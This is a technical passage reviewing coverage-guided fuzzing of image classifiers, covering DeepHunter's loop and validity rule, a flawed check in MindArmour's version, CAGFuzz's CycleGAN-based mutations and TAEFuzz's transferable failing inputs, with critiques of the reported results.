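Partly erased digits are harder to catch. If blackout removes the left side of an 8, the result may look like a 3, and a network that classifies it as a 3 is arguably right. Limiting the number of changed pixels doesn't solve this. *Provably Valid and Diverse Mutations of Real-World Media Data for DNN Testing* (Yuan, Pang and Wang, 2021) compares two altered versions of a handwritten 1, one missing most of its stroke and the other rotated and rescaled but still readable. The erased version has fewer changed pixels, so the limit would favour the wrong image. For digits, the share of the stroke's brightness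 that has disappeared is a better warning sign, and a person should check the images that lost the most.

Some failures disappear when the networks run on the saved image. If the program doesn't clip pixel values before running the networks, a network may receive impossible values such as −40 or 300, a problem Yuan and colleagues found in other fuzzers. These values may raise the measured coverage, but the saved image looks valid because image libraries clip values to the normal range when they save a file. Rounding to whole numbers can also remove a failure that depended on a tiny difference. The tester can filter out these failures by reloading each saved image, running all the networks on it, and keeping it only if they still disagree.

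A search can also run for a long time without changing the image. This happens when blackout keeps sampling patches that it rejects or that are already black, or when an occlusion update is so small that rounding removes it. Recording the largest pixel change after each update reveals a stalled search as a long run of zeros.

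## Running a DeepHunter campaign

DeepHunter needs one model, a set of images the model classifies correctly, and access to its neurons' outputs. It doesn't calculate gradients, so a mutation operator can be any function that turns one image into another.

DeepHunter's developers described it in several papers, and the details differ. A 2018 preprint, one version of which is titled *Coverage-Guided Fuzzing for Deep Neural Networks*, sets out the loop and the validity rule. Xie and colleagues published the full conference paper in July 2019 at ISSTA, a software testing conference. *Coverage-guided Fuzzing for Feedforward Neural Networks*, a short tool paper by Xie, Chen and colleagues from the same year, gives the commands and some failure counts.

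### The loop in order

The preprint's version of the loop works on batches of images:

1. Divide the seeds into batches and put the batches in a pool.
2. Select a batch, preferring those that DeepHunter has used least often.
3. Share out a number of mutations among the images in the batch. Images that have changed little so far get more, because they have more room left before they reach the validity limit.
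4. Apply a randomly chosen operator with random settings to an image. Check the result against the validity rule, and try again if it breaks the rule, up to a maximum number of attempts.
5. Run the model on the mutant. If its label differs from the seed's, save the mutant as a failing input.
6. Collect the mutants that still get the right label into a new batch, and measure which parts of the network they cover.
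7. Add the new batch to the pool if it raises coverage. Otherwise discard it.

DeepHunter checks a mutant's validity before running the model, so rejecting one takes some pixel arithmetic but no model execution. It removes failing inputs from the loop at step 5 so that near-copies of one failure don't inflate its count.

Batches suit graphics cards, which can process many images at once. But in step 7, if one mutant reaches new coverage, its whole batch enters the pool. In the 2019 tool paper, DeepHunter instead keeps or discards each mutant separately. That rule is the better choice for a reimplementation unless speed matters more than keeping redundant mutants out of the pool.

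### Eight transformations

Four of DeepHunter's operators change pixel values. Contrast multiplies them by a factor, brightness adds the same amount to all of them, blur averages each pixel with its neighbours, and noise alters pixels at random. The other four are geometric. Translation shifts the picture, scaling resizes it, shearing slants it, and rotation turns it.

DeepHunter can apply the pixel operators many times to the same image, but it allows only one geometric operator in the whole chain from seed to failing input. Xie and colleagues say that, in their experience, repeated geometric changes tend to produce invalid images. Nine rotations of 20 degrees in the same direction turn a 6 into a 9, and several shifts can push a digit off the edge of the picture.

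To enforce this, the program stores a flag with every image it keeps. Once a geometric operator has produced an image, the program can only change the contrast, brightness, blur or noise of that image's descendants.

### The validity rule

The rule for accepting a mutant *x′* uses the two measures introduced earlier, L0 (the number of changed pixels) and L∞ (the largest change to any pixel). It compares *x′* with a reference image *r*:

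$$x'\text{ is valid if }\begin{cases}L_\infty(r,x')\le 255 & \text{when } L_0(r,x')<\alpha\cdot\mathrm{size}(r)\\[2pt] L_\infty(r,x')<\beta\cdot 255 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here size(*r*) is the number of pixels, and α and β are fractions that the tester sets. The upper line applies when very few pixels change, and lets them take any value, since no change to an ordinary image can exceed 255. The lower line applies when many pixels change, and limits how much each one can change.

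Suppose α is 0.02 and β is 0.2. A 28 × 28 digit has 784 pixels, and 2 per cent of that is 15.68. A mutant with up to 15 changed pixels is always valid, but if 16 or more pixels change, every change must be smaller than 51 levels.

In images this small, changing the few pixels the rule allows can turn one digit into another. Fifteen white pixels can form a stroke two pixels thick and seven long, which might close the top of an open 4 and make it a 9. On a 224 × 224 photograph, 2 per cent is about 1,000 pixels, enough for a solid square 31 pixels wide that could hide a distant traffic light. The rule therefore only roughly ensures that images stay recognisable.

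The reference image is initially the seed. When DeepHunter applies a geometric operator, it also applies that operator with the same settings to the seed, and the result becomes the new reference. Without this step, almost any rotation or shift would break the rule. For example, moving a white stroke sideways by two pixels changes some pixels from black to white and others from white to black, a difference of up to 255 levels, although the digit looks the same.

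The rule doesn't limit the geometric change, because the reference image has undergone the same change. If the program rotates a digit by 90 degrees, it also rotates the reference, so the L0 distance between them is zero. Only the tester's allowed range of angles, combined with the limit of one geometric change, prevents such mutants.

### A chain that passes twice and then fails

This example uses a handwritten 7 with strokes at pixel value 200 on a black background, and the same values of α and β. The model's answers below are invented.

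| Step | Operator | Reference image | Largest change from reference | Model's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Brighten by 30 levels | The seed | 30 | 7 |
| 2 | Rotate by 10 degrees | The seed, rotated by 10 degrees | 30 | 7 |
| 3 | Add noise of up to 15 levels | The seed, rotated by 10 degrees | 45 | 1 |

All three mutants change more than 15 pixels, so the limit of 51 applies. They stay within it and are therefore valid. The model still outputs 7 for the first two. If both also raise coverage, DeepHunter keeps them and can mutate them further. The third mutant is a failing input, reached after three executions and two intermediate inputs.

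If the program had compared the second mutant with the seed itself, it would have rejected a readable 7, because the rotation moved parts of the stroke onto what used to be background and changed pixels there from 0 to 230.

Comparing each mutant only with its parent causes the opposite problem. Suppose the noise in step 3 changed pixels by up to 40 levels. That change alone is within the limit of 51, but added to the earlier brightening, it could leave some pixels 70 levels from the reference. DeepHunter would reject this mutant, but a program that compared it only with its parent would accept it.

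Real chains can be much longer. *DeepHunter*'s developers published some on a web page, *Examples of DeepHunter Fuzz Testing Results*. In one, the model still classifies a handwritten 3 correctly after fourteen mutations but gets it wrong after the fifteenth. By then the 3 has dots around it that roughly form a rectangle or a zero. The developers argue that random mutation without coverage guidance would have great difficulty producing such an image, but the page doesn't include an unguided run for comparison. The chain took at least fifteen executions, not counting the other mutants DeepHunter tried along the way.

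### Coverage criteria

DeepHunter can use several measures to decide whether a mutant has reached something new. The 2018 preprint tested six and the 2019 papers five. One of the five is plain neuron coverage, and the other four come from DeepGauge, an earlier set of criteria that measure each neuron's output in more detail. The definitions use the lowest and highest output each neuron produced on the training data.

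Suppose a neuron's outputs ranged from 0 to 10 during training, and four test images give outputs of 1, 3, 3.5 and 12. The threshold for neuron coverage is 5.

| Criterion | What it counts | Result for this neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | Neurons whose output exceeds the threshold on at least one input | Covered, because of the 12 |
| *k*-multisection coverage | Sections reached, after dividing each neuron's training range into *k* equal parts | With *k* = 5, two of five sections (0–2 and 2–4) |
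| Neuron boundary coverage | Regions reached outside the training range, two for each neuron: below the lowest output and above the highest | One of two |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | Neurons whose output goes above the highest training output | Covered, because of the 12 |
| Top-*k* neuron coverage | Neurons that are among the *k* most active in their layer on at least one input | Depends on the rest of the layer |

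The *k* in *k*-multisection coverage is the number of sections, often 100 or more, while the *k* in top-*k* coverage is a number of neurons and is usually small.

Boundary coverage is limited in networks of ReLU units, whose output can't go below 0. If a neuron's lowest training output was 0, no input can reach the region below that value. When this is true of every neuron, boundary coverage can't exceed 50 per cent, and it selects the same mutants as strong activation coverage.

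DeepHunter records coverage as an array of zeros and ones. Neuron coverage uses one entry per neuron, or 268 for the LeNet-5 that Pei and colleagues tested. *k*-multisection coverage with 100 sections uses 100 entries per neuron, or 26,800 for the same network. A mutant counts as new if it changes even one entry from 0 to 1, so DeepHunter will usually keep many more mutants under a finer criterion.

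### Selecting what to mutate next

Xie and colleagues compared four selection strategies in 2019. Two of them, taken from the earlier tools DeepTest and TensorFuzz, favour recently added images, as ordinary software fuzzers do. Another, the uniform strategy, gives every image in the pool the same chance of being selected.

The fourth, DeepHunter's own, lowers an image's chance each time the fuzzer uses it. The preprint applies it to batches. If *f(B)* is the number of times DeepHunter has already fuzzed batch *B*, the probability is:

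$$P(B)=\begin{cases}1-f(B)/\gamma & \text{if } f(B)<(1-p_{\min})\,\gamma\\[2pt] p_{\min} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The tester sets γ, which controls how quickly the probability falls as a batch is reused, and *p*min, which stops it from reaching zero. With γ = 10 and *p*min = 0.2, a new batch has a probability of 1, a batch used four times has 0.6, and a batch used eight or more times has 0.2. These probabilities need not sum to 1, since several batches can be new at once. A program can draw a batch at random and accept it with that batch's probability.

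The choice of initial seeds also matters. Zhi, Xie and colleagues (2024) studied this on four image sets in *Seed Selection for Testing Deep Neural Networks*. They report that DeepHunter found more failures when it started from the images on which the model was least confident than when it started from the same number of random ones (results page *RQ1 & RQ2*). They also report that larger seed sets can lead to more distinct errors but hardly change coverage once the set reaches a certain size (results page *Time cost of seed selection*), so a tester who watched only coverage would stop adding seeds too early.

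### Commands

The tool paper gives two commands. The first runs the training data through the model and saves the range of each neuron's outputs:

```
python profile.py -model MODEL -train TRAINING_DATA -o PROFILE
```

Plain neuron coverage doesn't need this step. The second command starts the fuzzer:

```
python image_fuzzer.py -i SEEDS -o RESULTS -model MODEL \
  -profile PROFILE -criteria CRITERION -select STRATEGY \
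  -random 0 -max_iteration 2000
```

Setting `-random` to 1 turns off coverage guidance, which makes it easy to run a control. DeepHunter puts failing inputs in a `crashes` folder, a name inherited from software fuzzing, and retained mutants in `queue`. Xie and colleagues suggest running the images in `queue` through the next version of the model, where any that now fail point to an error introduced by the update.

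### What the experiments found

The preprint reports experiments on seven networks and three image sets: MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The 2019 tool paper has the clearest failure counts. In it, Xie and colleagues took 500 MNIST test images that LeNet-4 classified correctly and ran DeepHunter for 2,000 iterations with different settings.

| Selection strategy | Coverage guidance | Failing inputs |
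|---|---|---|
| Frequency-aware (DeepHunter's own) | Neuron coverage | 2,096 |
| Frequency-aware | Top-*k* | 2,032 |
| Frequency-aware | Strong activation | 1,858 |
| Frequency-aware | Boundary | 1,743 |
| Frequency-aware | *k*-multisection | 1,124 |
| Uniform | Neuron coverage | 2,030 |
| Recent first (TensorFuzz) | Neuron coverage | 680 |
| Recent first (DeepTest) | Neuron coverage | 677 |
| Random | None | 390 |

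Each iteration took about 0.24 seconds on a 28-core server, so 2,000 iterations took roughly eight minutes. The paper doesn't give the number of mutants per iteration or enough information to calculate the yield.

The selection strategy greatly affected how many failures were found. With neuron coverage guiding the run, both recent-first strategies found about a third as many failures as uniform selection, probably because most of the run went to the descendants of a few seeds. DeepHunter's own formula beat uniform selection by only 3 per cent, and the paper reports a single count for each setting, so that difference could easily be due to chance. Picking at random from the pool seems to work about as well and needs no settings.

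DeepHunter found the fewest failures with the *k*-multisection criterion, even though it is the most detailed of the five. One plausible reason is that almost any small change moves some neuron into a new section. The pool then fills up with mutants that barely differ from their parents, and DeepHunter spends its iterations on those.

Random testing found 390 failures, while uniform selection with coverage guidance found 2,030. This gap may be weaker evidence for coverage than it looks, because Xie and colleagues don't say whether the random mode keeps its passing mutants as parents. If it discards them, every random mutant is a single change away from its seed, while the guided runs can accumulate many changes. Those longer chains could account for much of the fivefold gap, whatever rule decides which mutants to keep. A fairer control would keep the same proportion of mutants but choose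 them at random.

The counts also include every mutant whose label changed. The 2,096 failures from 500 seeds average about four per seed, and the paper doesn't report how many of them are near-copies or how many a person could still read. The tool paper reports only coverage for ResNet-20, the larger of its two networks. On both ResNet-20 and LeNet-4, random testing reached higher *k*-multisection coverage than either of the recent-first strategies.

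In the ISSTA conference programme, Xie and colleagues reported that 98 per cent of mutants were valid, in that they kept the seed's meaning. The paper's published abstract says "up to" 98 per cent, so the figure should be read as the best result.

The same two abstracts differ on quantization, which stores a network's numbers less precisely so that it can run on a phone. A failure here is an input that the original and quantized models handle differently. According to the programme, DeepHunter found four times as many of these failures as TensorFuzz on MobileNet, a small network for mobile devices. The published abstract omits that figure and includes only the claim that DeepHunter is useful for finding such failures when guided by criteria that cover behaviour outside the training range, such as boundary coverage.

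### MindArmour's version

Huawei includes a fuzzer based on DeepHunter in MindArmour, the security toolkit for its MindSpore deep learning framework. This fuzzer is easier to find and install than the original research code, but it differs from the published method in ways that affect the results.

The most serious discrepancy is in the validity check in MindSpore's *mindarmour.fuzz_testing.fuzzing*, where the function `_is_trans_valid` sets α to 0.02 and β to 0.2. Its description matches the published rule: a mutant with few changed pixels is valid, and one with many is valid only if the changes are small. The code does the reverse. If more than 2 per cent of the values have changed, it accepts any mutant whose largest change is below 256, which is true of every 8-bit image. If 2 per cent or fewer have changed, it requires the largest change to be below 51.

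| Values changed | Largest change | Published rule | MindArmour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | Below 51 | Valid | Valid |
| Few | 51 or more | Valid | Rejected |
| Many | Below 51 | Valid | Valid |
| Many | 51 or more | Rejected | Valid |

MindArmour would therefore reject a digit with one white dot in the corner but accept a solid white square in place of the digit. The same faulty lines appear in an early version from Huawei and in release 1.5 from MindSpore.

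Swapping the two branches back isn't enough, because MindArmour has no reference image and the function compares each mutant with its parent instead. With the branches in the right order, the function would reject most rotations and shifts, since these change many pixels by large amounts, but it would still let small brightness changes add up without limit. The reversed check lets geometric mutants through, which happens to hide the lack of a reference image.

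The example in the documentation also has a problem with scale. Its images use values from 0 to 1, so no value can change by more than 1. Both limits, 51 and 256, are far above this, so the check accepts everything in either order. The same example allows rotations of 90 degrees, which are unsuitable for handwritten digits.

A corrected check is short:

```python
def is_valid(reference, mutant, alpha=0.02, beta=0.2, top=255):
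    diff = np.abs(reference.astype(float) - mutant.astype(float))
    if np.count_nonzero(diff) < alpha * diff.size:
        return True
    return diff.max() < beta * top
```

For images on a 0 to 1 scale, `top` should be 1. The conversion to `float` matters because 8-bit subtraction wraps around, so 10 − 20 gives 246. On colour images, the function counts red, green and blue values separately, as MindArmour's does. The caller must store a reference with every mutant and update it after a geometric change.

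Several other parts of the code need attention before a long run:

- MindArmour adds a mutant to the pool whenever coverage rises, even if the model has misclassified it. Failing inputs can therefore have failing descendants, which inflates the count.
- It removes each image from the pool after choosing it, so an image gets only one round of mutations, 20 by default. It doesn't use DeepHunter's frequency-aware selection. If the tester supplies a single seed, the loop never starts.
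- For *k*-multisection coverage, the code includes a minimum gain that would require a mutant to reach new sections equal in number to more than a tenth of the neurons, or 27 for a network with 268. A faulty type check means that this minimum never applies, and one new section is enough.
- The report gives no attack success rate when every adversarial attack succeeds, because the code treats that case as if there were no result.

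The fuzzer also runs the model far more often than necessary. After getting predictions for a group of 20 mutants, it measures coverage on the first mutant, then on the first two, and so on up to all 20. This adds 210 executions to the original 20, for an average of 11.5 per mutant. Recording the neuron outputs during the first pass would reduce this to one per mutant. Anyone who measures yield with MindArmour should make that change first, because the repeated coverage runs would outweigh any saving from a better step size.

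## Mutating with a trained generator in CAGFuzz

DeepHunter mutates images with eight hand-written transformations and uses pixel limits to decide which results are valid. Zhang and colleagues object that the transformed images look unnatural and that a pixel limit cannot show whether a picture still has the same meaning. They also object to gradient methods such as DeepXplore, because a change calculated from one network may have little effect on another.

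CAGFuzz learns small changes from the images, without using the model under test, and checks each mutant by comparing features that a separate network extracts. The results below come from a revised version of the 2019 preprint. Zhang and colleagues published the work in *IEEE Transactions on Software Engineering* in 2022, with a partly different author list.

### Training the generator

CAGFuzz first splits a data set into two equal halves, X and Y, and trains a CycleGAN between them. CycleGAN translates images from one collection into the style of another without matched pairs. Its best-known example turns photographs into Van Gogh paintings and back.

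A CycleGAN consists of four networks trained together. Generator *P* turns an image from X into one that looks as if it came from Y, and generator *Q* does the reverse. Discriminator *D_Y* tries to distinguish real Y images from those that *P* made, and *D_X* does the same for *Q*. The adversarial loss for *P* and *D_Y* is:

$$\min_P\max_{D_Y}\;\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\log D_Y(y)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\log\big(1-D_Y(P(x))\big)\big]$$

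*D_Y(y)* is the probability the discriminator assigns to image *y* being real, and 𝔼 is an average over the training images. Training adjusts *D_Y* to raise the total by scoring real images high and generated ones low, and adjusts *P* to lower it by making images that *D_Y* scores as real. *Q* and *D_X* have a corresponding loss. CycleGAN uses squared errors instead of logarithms because the logarithms made training unstable, but the aim is the same.

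This loss only requires *P(x)* to look like some image in Y, so *P* could turn a 3 into a 7. The cycle-consistency loss discourages this by requiring the return trip to end where it began:

$$L_{\text{cycle}}=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\lVert Q(P(x))-x\rVert_1+\mathbb{E}_{y}\,\lVert P(Q(y))-y\rVert_1$$

The double bars stand for L1 distance, the measure used earlier for DeepXplore's images. CAGFuzz sends a seed *x* through *P* and then *Q*, and uses the reconstruction *Q(P(x))* as the mutant. Here is an invented example with four pixels:

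| Image | Pixel values | L1 distance from seed |
|---|---|---|
| Seed, *x* | 0, 120, 250, 5 | 0 |
| Translated image, *P(x)* | 40, 90, 200, 60 | 175 |
| Reconstruction, *Q(P(x))* | 3, 116, 247, 9 | 14 |

The translated image can be far from the seed, because the cycle loss measures only the reconstruction. The loss keeps mutants close to their seeds on average, but it doesn't limit any single mutant. It also adds up the changes to all pixels, so a distance of 1,568 on a 28 × 28 digit could mean a change of 2 levels to every pixel, which nobody would notice, or about six pixels switched from black to white.

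The mutation in CAGFuzz is the reconstruction error that remains when the generator's training stops, so better training makes the mutation operator weaker. If the cycle loss reached zero, every reconstruction would be identical to its seed, and the generator would be useless for fuzzing. CAGFuzz has no setting for step size, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot control the perturbations.

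How the tester splits the data matters for a similar reason. Photographs and paintings look different, so *P* has to change something. But if the tester split MNIST at random, both halves would look alike, and generators that returned every image unchanged would do well on both losses. Zhang and colleagues divided the data by hand and had three observers exchange images between the halves to make the split less subjective. They don't explain what visual difference the two halves should have.

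### The fuzzing loop

Once the generator is trained, CAGFuzz repeats these steps for a set number of iterations:

1. Pick a parent image from the pool, favouring recent additions.
2. Pass it through the generator several times to make a group of mutants. The error experiment describes ten per image.
3. Use VGG-19, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, to extract features from the parent and each mutant, and calculate how similar they are.
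4. Keep the five most similar mutants.
5. Run the model under test on those five and measure neuron coverage.
6. Add a mutant to the pool if its coverage is higher than its parent's.

The output is everything in the pool at the end.

Zhang and colleagues released code for each part separately, with instructions to run the parts in turn. `CycleGAN_model.py` trains the generator, `vgg19_feature.py` extracts features, and `Keras_coverage.py` measures coverage. A tester would have to write the loop that connects them. The coverage example also needs changing, because it gives LeNet-1 a 32 × 32 colour picture of a frog, while the paper's LeNet-1 takes 28 × 28 greyscale digits.

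### Ten copies of one mutant

Step 2 makes sense only if the generator produces a different image each time. In the published formulas, *P* and *Q* take an image as their only input, so a trained generator always gives the same reconstruction of a given parent. Ten passes therefore produce ten identical mutants, and the "five most similar" are copies of the same image.

An implementation could avoid this by leaving some randomness switched on, such as dropout, which disables random neurons during training, but the published algorithm includes no such step. Without it, each seed leads to a single chain of images, each a reconstruction of the one before. DeepHunter, by contrast, can branch at every image by drawing another operator or setting.

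A tester can check an implementation by passing one seed through the generator twice and subtracting the results. If every pixel difference is zero, there are two simple repairs. The tester can save the generator at several points in training and choose among the saved versions at random, or add faint noise to the parent before the first pass, although adding noise brings back a hand-written operator.

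### Checking meaning with VGG-19

The feature check compares two lists of 4,096 numbers, one for the parent and one for the mutant. Zhang and colleagues describe them as the output of VGG-19's last layer, but that layer has only 1,000 outputs, one for each ImageNet class. Their code takes the features from the layer before it, which has 4,096 outputs.

For feature lists *u* and *v*, cosine similarity is:

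$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity measures how closely the proportions of two lists of numbers match, regardless of the lists' overall size. For example, (3, 0, 4) and (6, 0, 8) have a similarity of 1, while (3, 0, 4) and (3, 1, 4) have a similarity of 25 / (5 × √26), or about 0.98.

The paper gives two conflicting rules for using this score. In the overview, CAGFuzz keeps a mutant if its similarity exceeds 0.9, but the algorithm keeps the five highest-scoring of ten mutants, even if all ten score below 0.9. A tester should apply the threshold first and then keep up to five of the mutants that pass.

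Ranking by similarity also favours mutants that barely changed. An exact copy of the parent scores 1 and ranks first, even though testing it can't reveal anything new.

Both rules compare a mutant with its parent, so small differences can accumulate over generations. If each mutant scores exactly 0.9 against its parent and every change goes in the same direction, the second generation scores 0.62 against the seed and the third 0.22. This is the worst case, but nothing in the loop prevents it. Comparing each mutant with the original seed, as DeepHunter does with its reference image, would fix the problem.

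The 0.9 threshold also probably doesn't mean the same thing for every data set. VGG-19 learned its features from photographs, and the code enlarges every image to 224 × 224 pixels before extracting them. A handwritten digit enlarged eight times looks very different from those photographs, so a 4 and a 9 may well have similar features. A tester can check this by calculating the similarity between many pairs of images from different classes. If a large share of the pairs exceed 0.9, the threshold doesn't ensure that a mutated image keeps its label.

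A different problem arises when VGG-19 is also the model under test, as in one of the ImageNet experiments. The filter then selects mutants that hardly change the features VGG-19 uses to calculate its answer. These mutants are the least likely to change that answer, so the filter makes failures harder to find.

### Choosing parents and measuring coverage

If image *i* joined the pool at time *tᵢ*, the probability of choosing it at time *t* is:

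$$h(i,t)=\frac{e^{t_i-t}}{\sum_j e^{t_j-t}}$$

Zhang and colleagues reason that recent images are more likely to lead to new coverage, and that this advantage should fade with time. But the current time *t* cancels out of the fraction, so an image's probability of selection falls only when newer images arrive. If images join the pool one time unit apart, the newest has a 63 per cent chance of selection, the next 23 per cent, and the third 9 per cent. The other images share the remaining 5 per cent.

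Recent-first selection did badly in DeepHunter's experiments. CAGFuzz's formula may have the same weakness, depending on its unit of time. If the unit is seconds, the loop will almost never return to an image a minute older than the newest one.

The coverage test makes this worse. A mutant passes if it activates more neurons than its parent, even if the pool already covers all of them, and the test doesn't detect duplicates. If the newest parent's only mutant passes once, it will pass every time CAGFuzz picks that parent, and the pool can fill with copies of the same image.

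The coverage counter in the released code keeps a running record of the neurons that any image has activated, so a tester can use it to apply the global rule.

### No check for failures

The published loop saves mutants based on their coverage and never compares the model's prediction with the seed's label. Misclassified mutants stay in the pool and can become parents, so counting failures in the final pool would count some faults many times, as with MindArmour.

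Adding the check takes no further executions, because the model has already produced a label during the coverage measurement. This version of steps 5 and 6 also replaces the comparison with the parent:

```python
label, active = run(model, mutant)   # one execution gives both
if label != seed_label:
    failures.append(mutant)
elif np.any(active & ~covered):      # a neuron no pool image activated
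    covered |= active
    pool.append((mutant, seed_label))
```

Here `active` and `covered` are arrays with one true or false value per neuron, and `covered` starts with the neurons that the seeds activate.

Counting executions understates how much computation CAGFuzz needs, because each mutant also takes two generator passes and a VGG-19 pass. When the model under test is as small as LeNet-1, which has 52 neurons, the VGG-19 check takes far more computation than running the model.

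### Errors found on three data sets

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues counted misclassifications. They took 2,000 correctly classified images from each data set and generated 2,000 mutants with each of four methods: CAGFuzz, DeepXplore, DeepHunter and the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). FGSM changes every pixel by the same amount in a single step, up or down depending on which raises the model's error.

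| Method | Errors on MNIST | Errors on CIFAR-10 | Errors on ImageNet | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAGFuzz | 894 | 284 | 720 | 1,898 |
| DeepHunter's transformations | 670 | 193 | 456 | 1,319 |
| FGSM | 162 | 69 | 278 | 509 |
| DeepXplore | 34 | 20 | 18 | 72 |

CAGFuzz's mutants failed 32 per cent of the time, against 22 per cent for DeepHunter's transformations. Zhang and colleagues could not find an open-source version of DeepHunter, so they wrote its eight transformations themselves and compared CAGFuzz with those. The comparison therefore leaves out DeepHunter's selection strategy and the chains of mutations that coverage guidance builds up.

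The DeepXplore counts are hard to believe. In 2017, DeepXplore found at least 827 disagreements from 2,000 MNIST seeds. With three networks, each should be the odd one out in roughly a third of the saved images, which would mean hundreds of failures per network. A count of 34 suggests many searches stopped before reaching a disagreement, or the settings were wrong for these models. Zhang and colleagues suggest DeepXplore performed badly because it doesn't constrain the images, but its constraints include lighting, occlusion and blackout rules.

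FGSM's error count depends heavily on how far it moves each pixel. A fair test would give all four methods the same limit on total perturbation, or have people judge which failures are valid. Zhang and colleagues instead assume that CAGFuzz's mutants keep their labels because their VGG-19 features match those of the original images. If this check lets through mutants that people would read as a different digit, some of the 894 MNIST "errors" are correct answers.

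### Neuron coverage results

CAGFuzz had the highest neuron coverage on six of the nine models. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Original images | FGSM | DeepHunter's transformations | DeepXplore | CAGFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 (MNIST) | 38.46 | 38.46 | 53.84 | 57.69 | 46.15 |
| LeNet-4 (MNIST) | 72.41 | 72.41 | 80.17 | 81.89 | 79.31 |
| LeNet-5 (MNIST) | 86.44 | 86.44 | 88.98 | 87.28 | 93.22 |
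| VGG-16 (CIFAR-10) | 50.99 | 47.30 | 59.71 | 55.39 | 62.32 |
| VGG-19 (CIFAR-10) | 55.33 | 55.47 | 57.34 | 56.02 | 58.51 |
| ResNet-20 (CIFAR-10) | 75.04 | 75.33 | 78.62 | 75.37 | 75.74 |
| VGG-16 (ImageNet) | 13.33 | 13.91 | 14.07 | 13.68 | 14.54 |
| VGG-19 (ImageNet) | 13.98 | 14.74 | 15.24 | 14.01 | 16.36 |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 76.88 | 77.28 | 76.44 | 77.96 | 78.26 |

On ImageNet, CAGFuzz beat the next best method by about one percentage point or less. Two entries are lower than the coverage of the original images, which is possible only because Zhang and colleagues measured the mutants separately instead of adding them to the originals. The table therefore doesn't show how many neurons the mutants activated that the originals had missed, which is what a tester would want to know.

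DeepXplore covered more of LeNet-1 and LeNet-4 than CAGFuzz did but exposed far fewer errors on MNIST. In these experiments, coverage was a poor predictor of the number of errors found.

### What retraining improved

In their introduction, Zhang and colleagues say that retraining with CAGFuzz's images improved VGG-16's accuracy by 12.14 per cent. This is the gain relative to the original accuracy, which rose by 10.53 percentage points, from 86.72 to 97.25 per cent.

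Zhang and colleagues added 65 per cent of the generated images to the training set and tested on the other 35 per cent together with the original CIFAR-10 test images. The retrained model had therefore been trained on images from the same generator that produced part of the test data, while the original model had not.

The retraining experiment may have trained the model on near-copies of test images, which would be a more serious problem. The seeds in the error experiment came from the test set, so if the retraining experiment used the same mutants, the retrained model could have done well by remembering them. A safer design would generate training mutants only from training images and report accuracy on ordinary and generated images separately.

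Another experiment tested the claim that CAGFuzz's images are useful for more than one model. The researchers trained networks on only 100 images for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10, then added one mutant per training image and trained again. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

| Model | No mutants | FGSM images made for this model | FGSM images made for the other two | CAGFuzz images |
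|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | 59.0 | 70.6 | 66.6; 68.6 | 72.6 |
| LeNet-4 | 62.6 | 71.6 | 66.6; 68.2 | 72.0 |
| LeNet-5 | 60.6 | 71.0 | 69.3; 64.6 | 74.3 |
| VGG-16 | 19.0 | 28.2 | 21.8; 24.0 | 30.2 |
| VGG-19 | 10.0 | 25.6 | 18.4; 21.4 | 27.0 |
| ResNet-20 | 15.0 | 40.0 | 33.8; 36.8 | 39.2 |

In every row, FGSM images helped most when they were made for the model being retrained, which supports the complaint about gradient methods. CAGFuzz's lead over those images is much less certain. The MNIST test sample had only 40 images, so one image changes accuracy by 2.5 percentage points, more than CAGFuzz's lead on LeNet-1 or LeNet-4. The CIFAR-10 networks had hardly learned anything, since guessing among ten classes gives 10 per cent accuracy. The experiment also needed a control with ordinary shifted or rotated copies, because almost any extra images might help a network trained on so few.

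### Failing inputs that transfer between models

Retraining tests only indirectly whether mutants are useful across models. A more direct test is to find inputs that make one model fail and run them on others. Ji, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this on ImageNet in *TAEFuzz*. Several of them had worked on the published version of CAGFuzz, but here they returned to gradients instead of using a trained generator.

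TAEFuzz calculates its changes on a surrogate, a model whose internal values the tester can read, and then runs the mutants on the target, so it can test a model available only through a web service. The basic method, MI, makes ten gradient updates and carries over part of the direction from one update to the next. VMI also uses gradients from slightly altered copies of the image, so the result depends less on quirks of the surrogate. TAEFuzz's own method, RMI, samples those copies at six different distances from the image.

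The table gives the percentage of 1,000 images that each target misclassified when the surrogate was Inception-v3, a standard ImageNet network. "Hardened" models had been trained on images designed to fool classifiers.

| Method | Inception-v4 | ResNet-101 | Hardened Inception-v3 | Hardened Inception-ResNet-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI | 44.9 | 36.0 | 13.5 | 6.6 |
| VMI | 71.5 | 59.4 | 32.4 | 17.9 |
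| RMI | 90.4 | 83.7 | 67.6 | 46.7 |
| RMI with neighbouring-pixel limits | 83.7 | 77.6 | 53.9 | 29.4 |

MI fooled Inception-v3 itself every time, so more than half of its failures did not carry over to other ordinary models. Zhang and colleagues were right that simple gradient changes can depend on the model that produced them, but RMI's results show that gradient methods can avoid this weakness. Ji and colleagues didn't include CAGFuzz in the comparison, so it is unclear whether failures found with a trained generator would carry over better.

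Failures transfer most easily between related designs. With ResNet-101 as the surrogate, images made with MI fooled ResNet-50 87.9 per cent of the time but Inception-v4 only 51.4 per cent. A tester who wants failures specific to one model should discard those that also fool related models. Someone testing a closed model should choose a surrogate as similar to it as possible.

The neighbouring-pixel limits in the last row restrict each pixel to the range of values around it, which keeps changes out of smooth areas such as sky, where people notice them easily. The limits reduced the score on LPIPS, a learned measure of visible difference, from 0.30 to 0.19, but the tests also found fewer failures. LPIPS is an automatic score rather than a human judgment, so it has some of the same uncertainty as CAGFuzz's VGG-19 check.

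The abstract's claim that TAEFuzz finds "up to 46.1% more errors" comes from a harder task, in which the target must give one particular wrong label. The figure is the difference in percentage points between success rates of 48.2 and 2.1 per cent, which amounts to about 23 times as many errors.

RMI took three times as long as VMI. With ten copies at each of six distances, RMI calculates 60 gradients per update, or 600 for each finished mutant. It calculates them all on the surrogate and runs the target only once per mutant.

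## What small steps cost, and when the cost is real

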